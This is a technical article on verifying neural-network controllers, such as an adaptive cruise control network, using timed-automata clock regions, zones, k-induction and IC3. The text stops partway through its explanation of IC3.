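# Can timed-automata regions make the verification of neural-network controllers tractable in real-time systems?

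## The question and the argument behind it

A neural-network controller is a trained network that controls a physical system such as a car or a drone. At regular intervals it receives measurements and returns a command, which the system responds to until the next one arrives. Formal verification means using a computer to prove mathematically that such a system never does what its designers have ruled out, such as driving into the car ahead. This is hard when the system includes a neural network, and most existing methods give guarantees that cover seconds of operation rather than hours.

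An older branch of verification deals with timing, and its theory is much better developed. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) added real-valued clocks to finite-state machines and proved that the infinitely many clock values fall into finitely many classes, called clock regions. An algorithm can then cover every possible timing by working through the classes. Alur and Dill were motivated by the control of physical systems, and they mention airplanes and toasters as examples that depend on correct timing. A neural controller in a car also runs on a clock, so it is reasonable to ask whether clock regions could make it practical to verify the network and the car together.

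### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control is the usual small example. One car follows another on a straight road, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the car behind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used as a benchmark in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools.

The two cars are the plant, which is the physical system under control. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, fixes how it moves next. Here that means a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car, six numbers in all. For the car behind, the equations are

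x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

where a prime marks a rate of change, a_c is the acceleration that the network commands, and the last term is air drag. The lead car obeys the same equations with a command of its own. The third equation gives every command a lag: the true acceleration needs roughly half a second to come close to a_c.

Every 0.1 s, the network receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed) and outputs a_c. Between readings, a_c stays constant while the cars keep moving, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. Control engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. The network and the plant form a closed loop because each one's output is an input to the other.

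Real hardware also takes time to evaluate the network, so a command may take effect some time after the reading it is based on. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) accounts for this delay by giving the controller's j-th run the whole interval from jT to (j+1)T, where T is the control period.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. A layer takes the vector x from the layer before it and computes

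max(0, Wx + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b hold numbers from training, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network built from such layers is a ReLU network. (The final output usually skips the maximum.) A neuron is off when the maximum returns zero and on otherwise. Once we know which of the 100 neurons are on, the network collapses to a plain affine function, a matrix times the input plus a constant. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns. Most of them never occur, and finding out which ones do is part of the work.

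In the benchmark scenario, the gap starts between 79 and 100 m, with the lead car at about 32 m/s and the car behind at about 30 m/s. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The car behind must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times its own speed, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. The tools must verify that it does so for 5 s.

### What a proof has to show

*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) reduces systems that combine digital control and physics to a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state. For the car, a state consists of the six plant numbers, the command currently on hold and the time since the last reading. One kind of transition lets time pass, and the other evaluates the network and replaces the command. A state is reachable if a finite chain of transitions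 leads to it from an initial state. For example, a 60 m gap is reachable if some permitted starting position leads to it. The system is safe if no bad state is reachable. In the benchmark, a state is bad if the gap is smaller than the required distance.

Testing can't cover this whole set of reachable states, because it samples one trajectory at a time and the starting positions alone form a continuum. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in wind. The network performed very well on average, and they discovered only through verification that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

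A failed proof also needs careful interpretation. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, ran one driving controller 1,000 times without any unsafe behaviour, but their verifier reported a possible violation after three time steps. The cause could be a rare event that sampling missed or loose bounds in the verifier, and they leave both possibilities open. A successful proof, in turn, covers only the equations used in it. In work on *NNV* (2020), an earlier verification tool, a cruise-control network trained on a linear model of the car worked well on that model, but the tool found it unsafe on a nonlinear one.

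Checking the network's commands one by one is not enough to establish safety, as a simplified car-following example shows. Suppose the lead car holds a constant speed, the gap closes at speed w, and the hardest possible braking is at rate B. Braking until the speeds match closes the gap by a further w²/(2B). With B = 5 m/s² and w = 10 m/s that is 10 m, so a car 9 m behind has not yet crashed, but an earlier mistake has made a crash unavoidable. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) state more generally, in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound.

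The same arithmetic gives a proof method. Braking can still prevent a crash from any state in the set 2Bp > w². After t seconds of full braking, the gap is p − wt + Bt²/2 and the closing speed is w − Bt. When these values are substituted into 2Bp − w², every term with t cancels, so the quantity is unchanged and the car is still in the set. Such a set is an inductive invariant if it contains the initial states, no transition leaves it, and it excludes the bad states. A controller that always applies full braking satisfies the second condition. For a neural network, the proof must show that every command it gives inside the set keeps the car there when held for 0.1 s. Teuber and colleagues base their proof for the cruise-control car on an invariant of this kind.

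An inductive invariant guarantees safety for all time, whereas the benchmark covers only 5 s. That is 50 evaluations of the network, compared with 36,000 in an hour's drive. Many definitions of safety in this field include a time limit. In *Closing the Loop*, for example, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call a system safe if it reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states within a fixed number T of steps. Kresse and colleagues distinguish safety up to a horizon from safety for all time, which can be certified if the states computed for one step all lie within those computed for the step before, because no new states can appear after that. Cruise control needs the second kind, since, as Teuber and colleagues observe, safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Extending a 5 s computation to an hour is rarely an option, because bounds on the reachable states tend to get looser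 with every step.

These looser bounds are a form of over-approximation, which nearly all methods need. An over-approximation is a model or set that contains every real behaviour and perhaps others. Suppose the network's exact output over some range of inputs is hard to determine, but certainly lies between −3 and −1 m/s². We can let the model car take any acceleration in that interval. If the model car never crashes, neither does the real one. But a crash in the model may be a spurious counterexample, which exists only because the model allows behaviour that the real car never shows.

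Some simplifications of a system add no new behaviour. A bisimulation groups states into classes so that if one state can take a step, every other state in its class can take a matching step to the same resulting class. For example, if a machine's only rule is that a valve may open once a clock has passed 3, the clock readings 7.2 and 9.8 are equivalent. In both cases the valve may open, waiting keeps the clock above 3, and a reset returns it to zero. If no class contains both good and bad states, exploring the classes is enough, and the individual states don't need to be explored.

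A problem is decidable if some algorithm always terminates with the right answer, and tractable if an algorithm can do this with realistic time and memory on systems of realistic size. Checking the on-off patterns of a ReLU network's units is enough to decide whether the network on its own can produce a forbidden output from a given range of inputs. This problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifying a closed loop can even be undecidable, because no algorithm can decide exact reachability for sufficiently general mixtures of discrete control and continuous motion.

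### The argument

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that all run at rate 1. Transitions can reset clocks to zero, and a transition may have a guard, a condition that compares clocks with constants. Alur and Dill give the example of a channel that delivers every message within 3 to 5 time units. The car's sampling fits this format exactly. A clock c starts at zero, the network runs when c reaches 0.1, and c resets to zero.

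The hope that clock regions will help with neural controllers can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Clock regions are finite in number and preserve reachability exactly.
2. Checkers based on induction can exploit clock regions without listing them.
3. The loop of network, plant and timing is a timed automaton, or some timed automaton contains all its behaviours.
4. That replacement is precise enough and small enough to prove the properties that matter.

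If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. If the real car could reach a bad state, then by Premise 3 the timed automaton could reach it too, but Premise 4 rules that out. Premise 4 also keeps the automaton to a manageable size, Premise 1 reduces the problem to finitely many classes, and Premise 2 gives a way to find the proof. Because the proof would be inductive, it would hold for a trip of any length, which is a large part of the approach's appeal.

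Premise 1 is a theorem about timed automata. Alur and Dill constructed the finite set of classes and used it for a decision procedure in PSPACE, so its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton's description. The number of classes can still be very large, and the running time can grow exponentially.

This is why Premise 2 matters, and it has good support. Kindermann, Junttila and Niemelä (2012), in *SMT-based Induction Methods for Timed Systems*, adapted two existing algorithms, k-induction and IC3, to systems with clocks. K-induction proves that no bad state occurs within k steps and that k good steps in a row are never followed by a bad one. IC3 builds an inductive invariant piece by piece by ruling out the predecessors of bad states. Their version of IC3 discards whole clock regions at a time without constructing the full system of regions, and it terminates because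 there are only finitely many regions to discard. How fast it runs has to be tested by experiment. However, every variable in their systems other than the clocks must take finitely many values, and a car's speed is neither a clock nor limited to finitely many values.

That puts at least the first half of Premise 3 in doubt. An example from Henzinger shows which parts of a system can be timed automata. A train approaches a crossing at 40 to 50 m/s, a gate closes at 9 degrees per second, and a controller has to react within a certain delay. If the delay is known, say 5 seconds, the controller is a timed automaton with a single clock. The train and the gate are not timed automata as they stand, because distance and angle do not advance at rate 1. In the cruise-control loop, the sampling clock corresponds to the gate controller, and the six plant variables correspond to the train. The network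 adds to the difficulty because its command depends on speeds and distances, while a timed automaton's guards can test only clocks.

The second half of Premise 3 is easy to satisfy, because a timed automaton that permits everything contains all behaviours of the car. But it also contains every imaginable crash, so it proves nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on Premise 4, which is also in doubt. The obvious way to build a better automaton is to cut the plant's state space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite machine. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that discrete models of this sort represent the environment faithfully, and that they are prone to combinatorial explosion. Cutting each of the car's six plant variables into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells before any clock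 is added. Larger cells reduce the number but produce more spurious crashes.

Still, a finite grid can be good enough for a small plant. Kresse and colleagues used the simplified car, which has just two plant variables, and controllers that give one fixed command per cell. After repairing the commands in some cells, they certified all five of their controllers for all time. Their method tracks boxes of distances and relative speeds from one control step to the next, without using clock regions.

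## Clock regions: how infinitely many clock values become finitely many classes

Premise 1 is that there are finitely many clock regions and that they preserve reachability exactly. Its proof shows which features of a timed automaton this result depends on.

### A watchdog with two clocks

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, which are the states of the underlying finite machine, and a finite set of clocks. Each edge leads from one location to another and has a guard, which is a list of comparisons between a clock and an integer, such as x < 3 or x = 2. An edge can also reset clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition of the same kind that must hold while the automaton stays there. Alur and Dill's 1994 definition has no invariants, but many later ones do, because without them nothing forces the automaton to leave a location.

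Formally, a state is a pair (ℓ, v) of a location ℓ and a valuation v, which assigns a non-negative real number v(x) to every clock x. All clocks start at zero. From then on the automaton can take two kinds of step:

- A delay of length δ ≥ 0 leads from (ℓ, v) to (ℓ, v + δ), where v + δ adds δ to every clock. The invariant of ℓ must hold throughout.
- A jump along an edge leads from (ℓ, v) to (ℓ′, v′). Here v must satisfy the guard, v′ is v with the edge's clocks set to zero, and v′ must satisfy the invariant of ℓ′.

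A watchdog timer makes a good small example. It supervises a program and steps in when the program hangs. Suppose the program must finish each job within 3 time units and must send a sign of life at least every 2 units while it works. Clock c measures the time since the job began, and clock d the time since the last signal. The watchdog starts in the location Working, whose invariant is c ≤ 3 and d ≤ 2. Four edges leave it:

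| Event | Guard | Clocks reset | Next location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program sends a signal | d < 2 | d | Working |
| The program finishes and starts a new job | c < 3 | c and d | Working |
| No signal has come in time | d = 2 | none | Stalled |
| The job has taken too long | c = 3 | none | Overrun |

Even this small machine has uncountably many states, since c and d can take any real values within their limits.

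Alur and Dill allow fractional constants and convert them to integers by multiplying all constants by the least common multiple of the denominators, which changes only the unit of time. The cruise-control car's sampling guard c = 0.1 becomes c = 1 when time is in tenths of a second. If the same model also had a limit of 0.25 s, the unit would have to be 0.05 s, and the two constants would become 2 and 5. A finer unit makes the constants larger, which increases the number of clock regions.

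### When two valuations are equivalent

For each clock x, let m_x be the largest constant that any guard, any invariant or the property under test compares with x. Two valuations v and w belong to the same clock region if they meet three conditions:

1. For every clock x, the values v(x) and w(x) have the same integer part, or both are greater than m_x.
2. For every clock x with v(x) ≤ m_x, v(x) is a whole number exactly when w(x) is.
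3. For every two clocks x and y with v(x) ≤ m_x and v(y) ≤ m_y, the fractional part of v(x) is at most that of v(y) exactly when the same holds for w.

The cut-off at m_x keeps the number of classes finite. After the watchdog stalls, its clocks increase without limit, but every guard gives the same result for c = 7 as for c = 700.

Below the cut-off, the integer part of a clock's value determines the result of most comparisons, but not all. For example, 3 and 3.2 have the same integer part and only 3 satisfies the guard c = 3, so whole numbers need a separate condition.

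The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach a whole number next, though it doesn't affect which guards hold now. Suppose c = 2.4, d = 1.7 and the program does nothing more. After 0.3 time units, d reaches 2 and the watchdog goes to Stalled. If instead c = 2.7 and d = 1.4, c reaches its limit of 3 after 0.3 time units and the watchdog goes to Overrun. The integer parts are the same in both cases, so a definition that ignored the order would put two states with different futures into one class.

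### Why equivalent states can match each other's steps

Let v and w be equivalent valuations, for example c = 2.4, d = 1.7 and c = 2.1, d = 1.9. To prove that clock regions form a bisimulation, we must show that w can match every step v can take and end in the same region.

It is easy to show that v and w remain equivalent after the same jump. The integer parts and the whole-number condition determine the result of every comparison with an integer up to m_x, so v and w satisfy the same guards. If an edge then resets some clocks, those clocks are zero in both valuations, and the others keep their integer parts and the order of their fractional parts. The reset clocks have fractional part zero, so they take the same place in that order in both valuations.

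Delays take more work. As time passes from v, the region stays the same until the clock with the largest fractional part reaches a whole number. In v this is d, after 0.3 units. In w it is also d, because the order is the same, but after only 0.1 units. Both valuations have now arrived in the region where d = 2 and c lies between 2 and 3. Suppose the watchdog moves to Stalled, where no invariant stops the clocks. Any further delay, however short, takes d past its cut-off in both cases. Then c reaches 3, after another 0.3 units from v and another 0.8 from w. The two valuations pass through the same regions in the same order, each at its own times. So whatever delay v makes, w can choose one that ends in the same region, and since the regions on the way are the same, the invariants hold for both or fail for both. (If some clock at or below its cut-off is already at a whole number, the region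 changes at once, and the argument continues from there.)

In *Formalized Timed Automata*, Wimmer checked this theorem with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows formally. The proof rests on three properties of regions, which concern delays, resets and guards. The delay property is the hardest to prove. The written proof that Wimmer followed handles it by "immediate induction", but formalizing that step took more work than the phrase suggests. Wimmer split the delay into a whole number of units and a remainder of less than one unit. A delay of n whole units raises every clock's integer part by n and leaves the fractional parts unchanged, so v + n and w + n are equivalent. For the remainder, the proof uses induction on the number of clocks that cross a whole number.

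Equivalent states can take matching steps, but those steps may take different amounts of time, so *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems* (2012) describes region equivalence as a time-abstract bisimulation. This is enough to check reachability, even with a time limit. To check whether the watchdog can reach Overrun within 10 units of being switched on, we can add a third clock that no edge resets and compare it with 10.

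Alur and Dill's decision procedure works on the region graph, whose nodes are pairs of a location and a clock region. The graph has an edge from one node to another if some state in the first can step to some state in the second. Because region equivalence is a bisimulation, a location is reachable in the automaton exactly when it is reachable in this finite graph, so an ordinary graph search can decide reachability.

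### What the proof relies on

The proof relies on all clocks running at the same rate. If they didn't, the order of the fractional parts would no longer determine which clock reaches a whole number first. Suppose c runs twice as fast as d, and d starts at 0.7, so d reaches 1 after 0.3 time units. If c starts at 0.3, it reaches 1 after d, in 0.35 units, but if it starts at 0.5, it reaches 1 before d, in 0.25 units. Yet both starting points are in the same clock region, 0 < c < d < 1.

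Regions also depend on guards comparing single clocks with integers. The valuations x = 0.2, y = 0.3 and x = 0.6, y = 0.9 are in the same region, but a guard x + y < 1 would separate them. Alur and Dill showed that allowing guards on sums of clocks makes it undecidable whether an automaton has any accepting run (the emptiness problem). A neural network's first layer computes weighted sums, so it would break the single-clock restriction even if all its inputs were clocks.

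Finally, resets set clocks to constants. Bouyer, Dufourd and colleagues, in *Updatable Timed Automata*, studied edges that can assign other values. The problem stays decidable if edges set clocks to constants other than zero, but it becomes undecidable if they can perform x := x − 1, whichever of the usual guards the automaton has. The region argument fails because subtraction can bring a clock back below the cut-off m_x, so its exact value above the cut-off still matters. With m_x = 3, the values 3.5 and 5.5 are equivalent, but subtracting 1 gives 2.5 and 4.5, which are not.

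The same paper proves undecidability by using the values of two clocks to simulate the counters of a two-counter machine, a simple kind of program for which no algorithm can decide whether it halts. To add 1 to one counter, the automaton waits for one time unit, which raises both clocks by 1, and then subtracts 1 from the other clock. The opposite assignment, x := x + 1, keeps the problem decidable if guards compare clocks only with constants, since a clock above its cut-off stays above it. If guards can also compare the difference of two clocks with a constant, this assignment makes the problem undecidable too.

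### How many clock regions there are

The watchdog's largest constants are 3 for c and 2 for d. Clock c can be at 0, 1, 2 or 3, in one of the three gaps between these numbers, or above 3, which makes 8 possibilities. Clock d has 6. Of the 48 combinations, 6 have both clocks inside gaps, where the fractional part of c can be smaller than that of d, equal to it or larger. Each of these 6 therefore splits into three regions, which adds 12 for a total of 60. Plotted with c and d as axes, the regions are 12 points, 30 line segments (some of them endless) and 18 open areas. Only 33 of the 60 occur in Working, because c is never smaller than d and the invariant limits both.

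For a general set C of clocks, Alur and Dill give the upper bound

|C|! · 2^|C| · ∏ (2m_x + 2)

where the product runs over all clocks x. For the watchdog this comes to 2 · 4 · 8 · 6 = 384, more than six times the true number, because the formula allows for every order and every tie even where the definition ignores them.

The factorial matters most when there are many clocks. Kindermann and colleagues tested their methods on an industrial model of an emergency diesel generator for a nuclear power plant, which has 24 clocks. Even if every clock's largest constant were 1, the bound would be about 3 × 10⁴⁵. The true number of regions is smaller, but it is at least 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, because when all the clocks lie between 0 and 1 and no two are equal, each possible order is a separate region. At one byte per region, these alone would fill 600 billion terabytes, so nobody builds the full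 region graph for such a model. By contrast, the cruise-control car's single sampling clock, measured in tenths of a second, has a largest constant of 1 and only four regions: 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, and above 1.

A cleverer algorithm can often avoid the full graph, but probably not always. Alur and Dill proved that the emptiness problem is PSPACE-complete, and so is reachability. Both are at least as hard as every other problem that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can guess a path through the region graph step by step and store only the current node. To prove hardness, Alur and Dill built a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks that simulates a Turing machine confined to n tape cells. The result also holds when time is discrete, so real-valued time is not the cause of the difficulty.

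Reachability can be hard even with few clocks. According to *Reachability in timed automata* (Srivathsan, 2022), the problem is much easier with one clock but already PSPACE-complete with two. Srivathsan also gives a three-clock example in which the goal is close in the automaton but far away in the state space. One loop resets x whenever x = 1, another resets y whenever y = 1, and the exit requires x = 0, y = 0 and z = 100. A run must therefore take both loops at each of the times 1 to 100, for a total of 200 jumps. Replacing 100 with a million adds four digits to the model's description and lengthens the shortest route to two million jumps.

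### Zones

Tools for timed automata work with zones, which usually cover many clock regions at once. In the watchdog, the clocks c and d are equal until the program sends its first signal, so the first zone is c = d with both between 0 and 2. A signal can come at any moment before d = 2, and letting time pass afterwards gives a second zone:

0 ≤ d ≤ 2,  c ≤ 3,  0 ≤ c − d < 2

This zone covers 26 clock regions. After a second signal, c − d can be anything from 0 to 3, and the resulting zone covers all 33 regions that occur in Working. More signals and new jobs add nothing new, so three zones are enough for this location.

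A difference bound matrix, or DBM, stores a zone as a table. The entry in row x and column y is an upper bound on x − y. An artificial clock 0, which always reads zero, turns limits on single clocks into limits on differences. The zone with 26 regions looks like this:

| | 0 | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| **c** | ≤ 3 | ≤ 0 | < 2 |
| **d** | ≤ 2 | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |

Different matrices can describe the same zone, because some bounds follow from others. For example, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 5 together imply x₁ ≤ 9. Tools therefore tighten every bound as far as possible. This amounts to finding shortest paths in a graph whose nodes are the clocks, and takes time proportional to the cube of the number of clocks. Once the matrices are tight, the remaining operations are fast. A tool checks whether one zone contains another by comparing the entries one by one. *Zone-based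 verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single reset or delay takes at most linear time in the number of clocks.

UPPAAL, the leading tool in the field, stores pairs of a location and a zone. Starting from the initial pair, it computes successors edge by edge and discards a new pair if a stored zone for the same location contains the new zone. By itself, this search may never end. In one of Srivathsan's examples, a loop resets x whenever x = 1 and nothing ever resets y. The zones after successive rounds are y − x = 0, y − x = 1, y − x = 2 and so on, and none contains another.

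Extrapolation, the traditional remedy, enlarges each zone by loosening bounds that lie beyond the largest constants, m_x for clock x and m_y for clock y. An upper bound on x − y that exceeds m_x becomes infinite, and one below −m_y becomes "less than −m_y". If both constants are 1, the zones y − x = 2 and y − x = 3 both become y − x > 1, and the search stops. Only finitely many matrices can result, so the search always terminates.

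How soon the search stops depends on the constants. Srivathsan describes an automaton in which one guard compares y with a million, but the edge before it always resets y. The search produces at least a million zones if it uses a single constant for the whole automaton, but three are enough if each location has its own constants, because the large constant doesn't matter at the location with the loop. UPPAAL uses such refinements by default.

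### A gap in the extrapolation

Extrapolation makes zones larger, so it could make a location look reachable when it is not. For years, tool developers assumed that this never happens. Bouyer (2002), in *Timed Automata May Cause Some Troubles*, searched the literature for a complete proof and found none. Several published proofs were incomplete, and one defined a different operation from the one implemented.

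Bouyer then showed that the belief was false for automata with diagonal guards, which compare the difference of two clocks with a constant. The counterexample has four clocks and a loop. After α rounds of the loop, the clocks satisfy

x₄ − x₂ = x₃ − x₁ = 2α + 5

and therefore x₂ − x₁ = x₄ − x₃. The edge to the last location requires x₂ − x₁ > 2 and x₄ − x₃ < 2, so no run can ever take it. But when α is large, extrapolation discards the bounds of size 2α + 5, and the equation between the differences is lost with them. The search then reports that the last location is reachable. Choosing larger constants doesn't help, because α can always be larger still. As Bouyer and colleagues state in their survey, every extrapolation with finitely many possible results fails on this automaton.

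An enlarged zone still contains every real behaviour, so the error could produce a spurious counterexample, but a tool's verdict that a bad location was unreachable remained correct. According to Wimmer, nobody noticed the error for nearly a decade because most models of practical interest have no diagonal guards. *Diagonal constraints handled efficiently in UPPAAL* (Reynier, 2007) describes UPPAAL's remedy, which was to remove diagonal guards during the search. This is always possible because diagonal guards make models shorter but not more expressive.

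Bouyer used clock regions to prove that extrapolation gives the right answer for automata without diagonal guards. An extrapolated zone stays within the regions that the original zone touches, so every state it adds is equivalent to some state in the original zone and can't reach any new location. Tools rely on this proof for correct results, though they don't list the regions.

This history was a good reason to have a machine check the whole argument. Wimmer's formalization does so in over 18,500 lines, from the definition of a timed automaton to the matrix operations and the corrected result on extrapolation. The work also exposed a smaller error in an earlier paper, where an induction hypothesis about zones was too weak for its proof. In *Verified Model Checking of Timed Automata*, Wimmer and Lammich then built a working checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. It reads models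 in UPPAAL's intermediate format, and the number of states it explores per second is within a factor of ten of a version of UPPAAL with a comparable algorithm. It is a prototype with some restrictions. For instance, the correctness theorem assumes a model without deadlocks, and properties can't mention clocks. Developers can use its answers to test faster tools, which is its intended purpose.

### Zone methods in 2025 and 2026

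Over the past fifteen years, a second way to stop the search has developed alongside extrapolation. It keeps the zones exact and changes how they are compared. The search drops a new zone if a single stored zone for the same location contains, for every valuation in the new zone, a valuation that can match all its future steps. In the example where y is never reset, y − x = 3 can be dropped once y − x = 2 is stored, since y is above its cut-off in both. The open-source tool TChecker uses this method. The test takes quadratic time in the number of clocks, like ordinary containment. The method also handles diagonal guards, though the test then becomes NP-complete. The proof that the search ends again uses clock regions. It works because the valuations that a given zone can match form a union of regions, and there are only finitely many such unions.

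*A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) describes zone graphs as the approach most current tools use. Much current work extends them to richer models and properties. *Model-checking real-time systems* (2025) constructs zone graphs for alternating automata with one clock, which can follow several branches of a run at once. *TEMPORA* (2025) deals with generalized timed automata, which also have clocks that refer to future events. For properties about what happens infinitely often, its search can drop one of two zones only if they match each other in both directions.

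Some questions need timing details that extrapolation discards. *Execution-Time Opacity Logic* (2026) is about whether a system's running time reveals a secret, so the exact duration of each run matters. The method adds a clock for the total time and exempts it from extrapolation, because extrapolation would merge different durations. With this exemption the search might never end, so it covers only runs up to a fixed length.

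Zones simplify only the clock part of a state. A search like UPPAAL's still goes through the combinations of locations and other variables' values one at a time. The diesel generator model has 130 non-clock variables, which allow at least 2¹³⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁹. Kindermann and colleagues turned to induction because a logical formula can describe many of these combinations at once.

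## k-induction and IC3 over clock regions

Induction methods represent sets of states by logical formulas and use a solver to answer questions about them. A SAT solver either finds values for Boolean variables that make a formula true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as c < 3 for a real-valued clock c.

### Induction over k steps

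In the earlier watchdog example, we want to prove that a job can stall only after it has run for at least 2 time units. A state is bad if the location is Stalled and c < 2. The property holds because c ≥ d throughout every run and the edge to Stalled requires d = 2.

Let a step be a jump followed by a delay, which may be zero. Write Init(s) if the watchdog can be in state s before its first jump, T(s, s′) if a step leads from s to s′, and P(s) if s is not bad. For a given k, k-induction checks that neither of these formulas has a solution:

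- Base case: Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)
- Inductive step: P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

The method starts with k = 0 and raises k by one whenever only the inductive step fails. A solution to the base case is a real run to a bad state, so the method stops and reports the bug. Checking only the base case for increasing k is called bounded model checking, which finds bugs but in practice can't prove that there are none.

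For the watchdog, k = 1 is not enough. The solver can pick the good state c = 1.5, d = 2 in Working and take the edge to Stalled, which leads to a bad state. No run reaches this good state, but the inductive step's path doesn't have to start at an initial state. Setting k = 2 proves the property because the path must then include another good state before this one, and there is none. A signal resets d, so after the following delay c is at least as large as d, and a new job makes the two clocks equal.

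The two checks are enough to show that no bad state is reachable. If one were, a shortest path to a bad state would have more than k steps, by the base case. The last k + 1 states of that path would be k good states followed by a bad one, which the inductive step rules out.

### Why different states are not enough

Some true properties fail the inductive step for every k. Suppose the watchdog has a leftover location called Test, which no other location leads to. One edge from Test returns to it and resets d, and another leads to a location called Off. The watchdog can never be in Off, but for every k there is a path that spends k states in Test and then goes to Off, so the inductive step fails.

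De Moura, Rueß and Sorea discuss a four-state machine with the same defect in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (2003). The standard remedy is to consider only paths that never repeat a state. This misses no reachable bad state, since a shortest path to one never visits a state twice. If the watchdog had no clocks, Test would be a single state and the proof would succeed at k = 2. In a machine with N states, a path without repeats has at most N states, so the method always terminates on finite machines.

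k-induction may not terminate on infinite-state systems. De Moura and colleagues give the example of an integer x that starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, so it never equals 3. But for every k, the path 3 − 2k, …, −1, 1, 3 consists of k different good states followed by a bad one, so the induction step always fails.

With real-valued clocks, the same thing can happen even if the clocks stay below 1. Let the watchdog be in Test with c = d = 0, and let it wait for 1/2 a unit, reset d, wait for 1/4, reset d, wait for 1/8, and so on. After each wait the clocks read

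(c, d) = (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25), (0.875, 0.125), …

No two of these states are equal, so a path in Test can be as long as we like. (If delays counted as steps of their own, it would be easier still to build a long path, because any wait can be cut into many short ones. This is one reason to combine each delay with a jump.)

From the second state onwards, however, every state on this path lies in the clock region 0 < d < c < 1. The repair is to require that all states on a path lie in different regions, where two states count as being in the same region only if they also agree on the location and all other variables. The inductive step then has the extra condition

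sᵢ ≁ sⱼ for all i < j

where ~ means "in the same region". With the watchdog's constants there are 60 clock regions, so no path can contain more than 60 states in Test, and the inductive step succeeds by k = 61 at the latest.

The extra condition is harmless because region equivalence is a bisimulation. Suppose sᵢ and sⱼ lie in the same region on a path to a bad state, with i < j. Then sᵢ can match every step that follows sⱼ and reach the same region as the bad state. The property compares clocks only with constants, so the new final state is also bad, and the new path is shorter. A shortest path to a bad state therefore never visits a region twice. De Moura and colleagues use this argument to show that k-induction is complete for timed automata, with the number of clock regions as a bound on k.

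That bound is far too large to be useful for a model with 24 clocks, but a proof may need a much smaller k. In the paper's experiments, the proof for a train-gate controller needed k = 5 and took 0.52 s on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

The condition is also hard to encode. Both states are unknown when the solver starts, so the formula has to refer to the integer and fractional parts of their clocks, which only some solvers allow. Kindermann and colleagues split every clock into two variables, one for each part. Two states are in different regions if they differ in a non-clock variable, the integer part of some clock, whether some clock has a whole-number value, or the order of two fractional parts, ignoring differences above the cut-offs. For 24 clocks, the order of fractional parts alone adds 24 · 23 = 552 alternatives to the condition, and a path of 11 states has 55 pairs of states that must be in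 different regions.

### IC3

We can also deal with Test by proving the stronger property that the watchdog is never in Test or Off, instead of looking at longer paths. Ordinary induction with k = 1 proves this. In general, the hard part is finding the right strengthening, which is what IC3 does.

Bradley introduced IC3 in 2011 in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* and later explained the idea with a small program in *Understanding IC3*. The program starts with x = y = 1 and repeatedly replaces x by x + 1 and y by x + y, computing both from the old values. We want to prove that y ≥ 1 always holds. Induction fails because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies y ≥ 1 but leads to y = 0. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. It suggests the lemma x ≥ 0, which is easy to prove by induction. With that lemma, the induction proof of y ≥ 1 works.

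If the program instead replaces both x and y by x + y, we can prove neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 on its own, because each depends on the other. If we assume y ≥ 1, every step preserves x ≥ 0, so x ≥ 0 is inductive relative to y ≥ 1. Larger groups of lemmas can depend on one another in more complicated ways, and an earlier algorithm of Bradley's that looked for one lemma at a time often failed to make progress on them.

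IC3 avoids this by working with lemmas that are only known to hold for a limited number of steps. It maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, called frames, with four properties:

- F₀ contains all initial states.
- Each frame is a subset of the next.
- No frame contains a bad state.
- Every successor of a state in Fᵢ is in Fᵢ₊₁.

Fᵢ therefore contains every state the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually many others. IC3 stores each frame as a list of clauses. A clause is a list of simple conditions, called literals, at least one of which must hold.

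The algorithm repeats the following procedure:

1. Check whether a state in Fₖ has a bad successor. If none does, add a new frame that contains all good states, and copy each clause forward to the next frame if it still holds there after one step. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, stop, because the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, take a state s in Fₖ with a bad successor. This creates a proof obligation (s, k), which means that s has to be removed from Fₖ.
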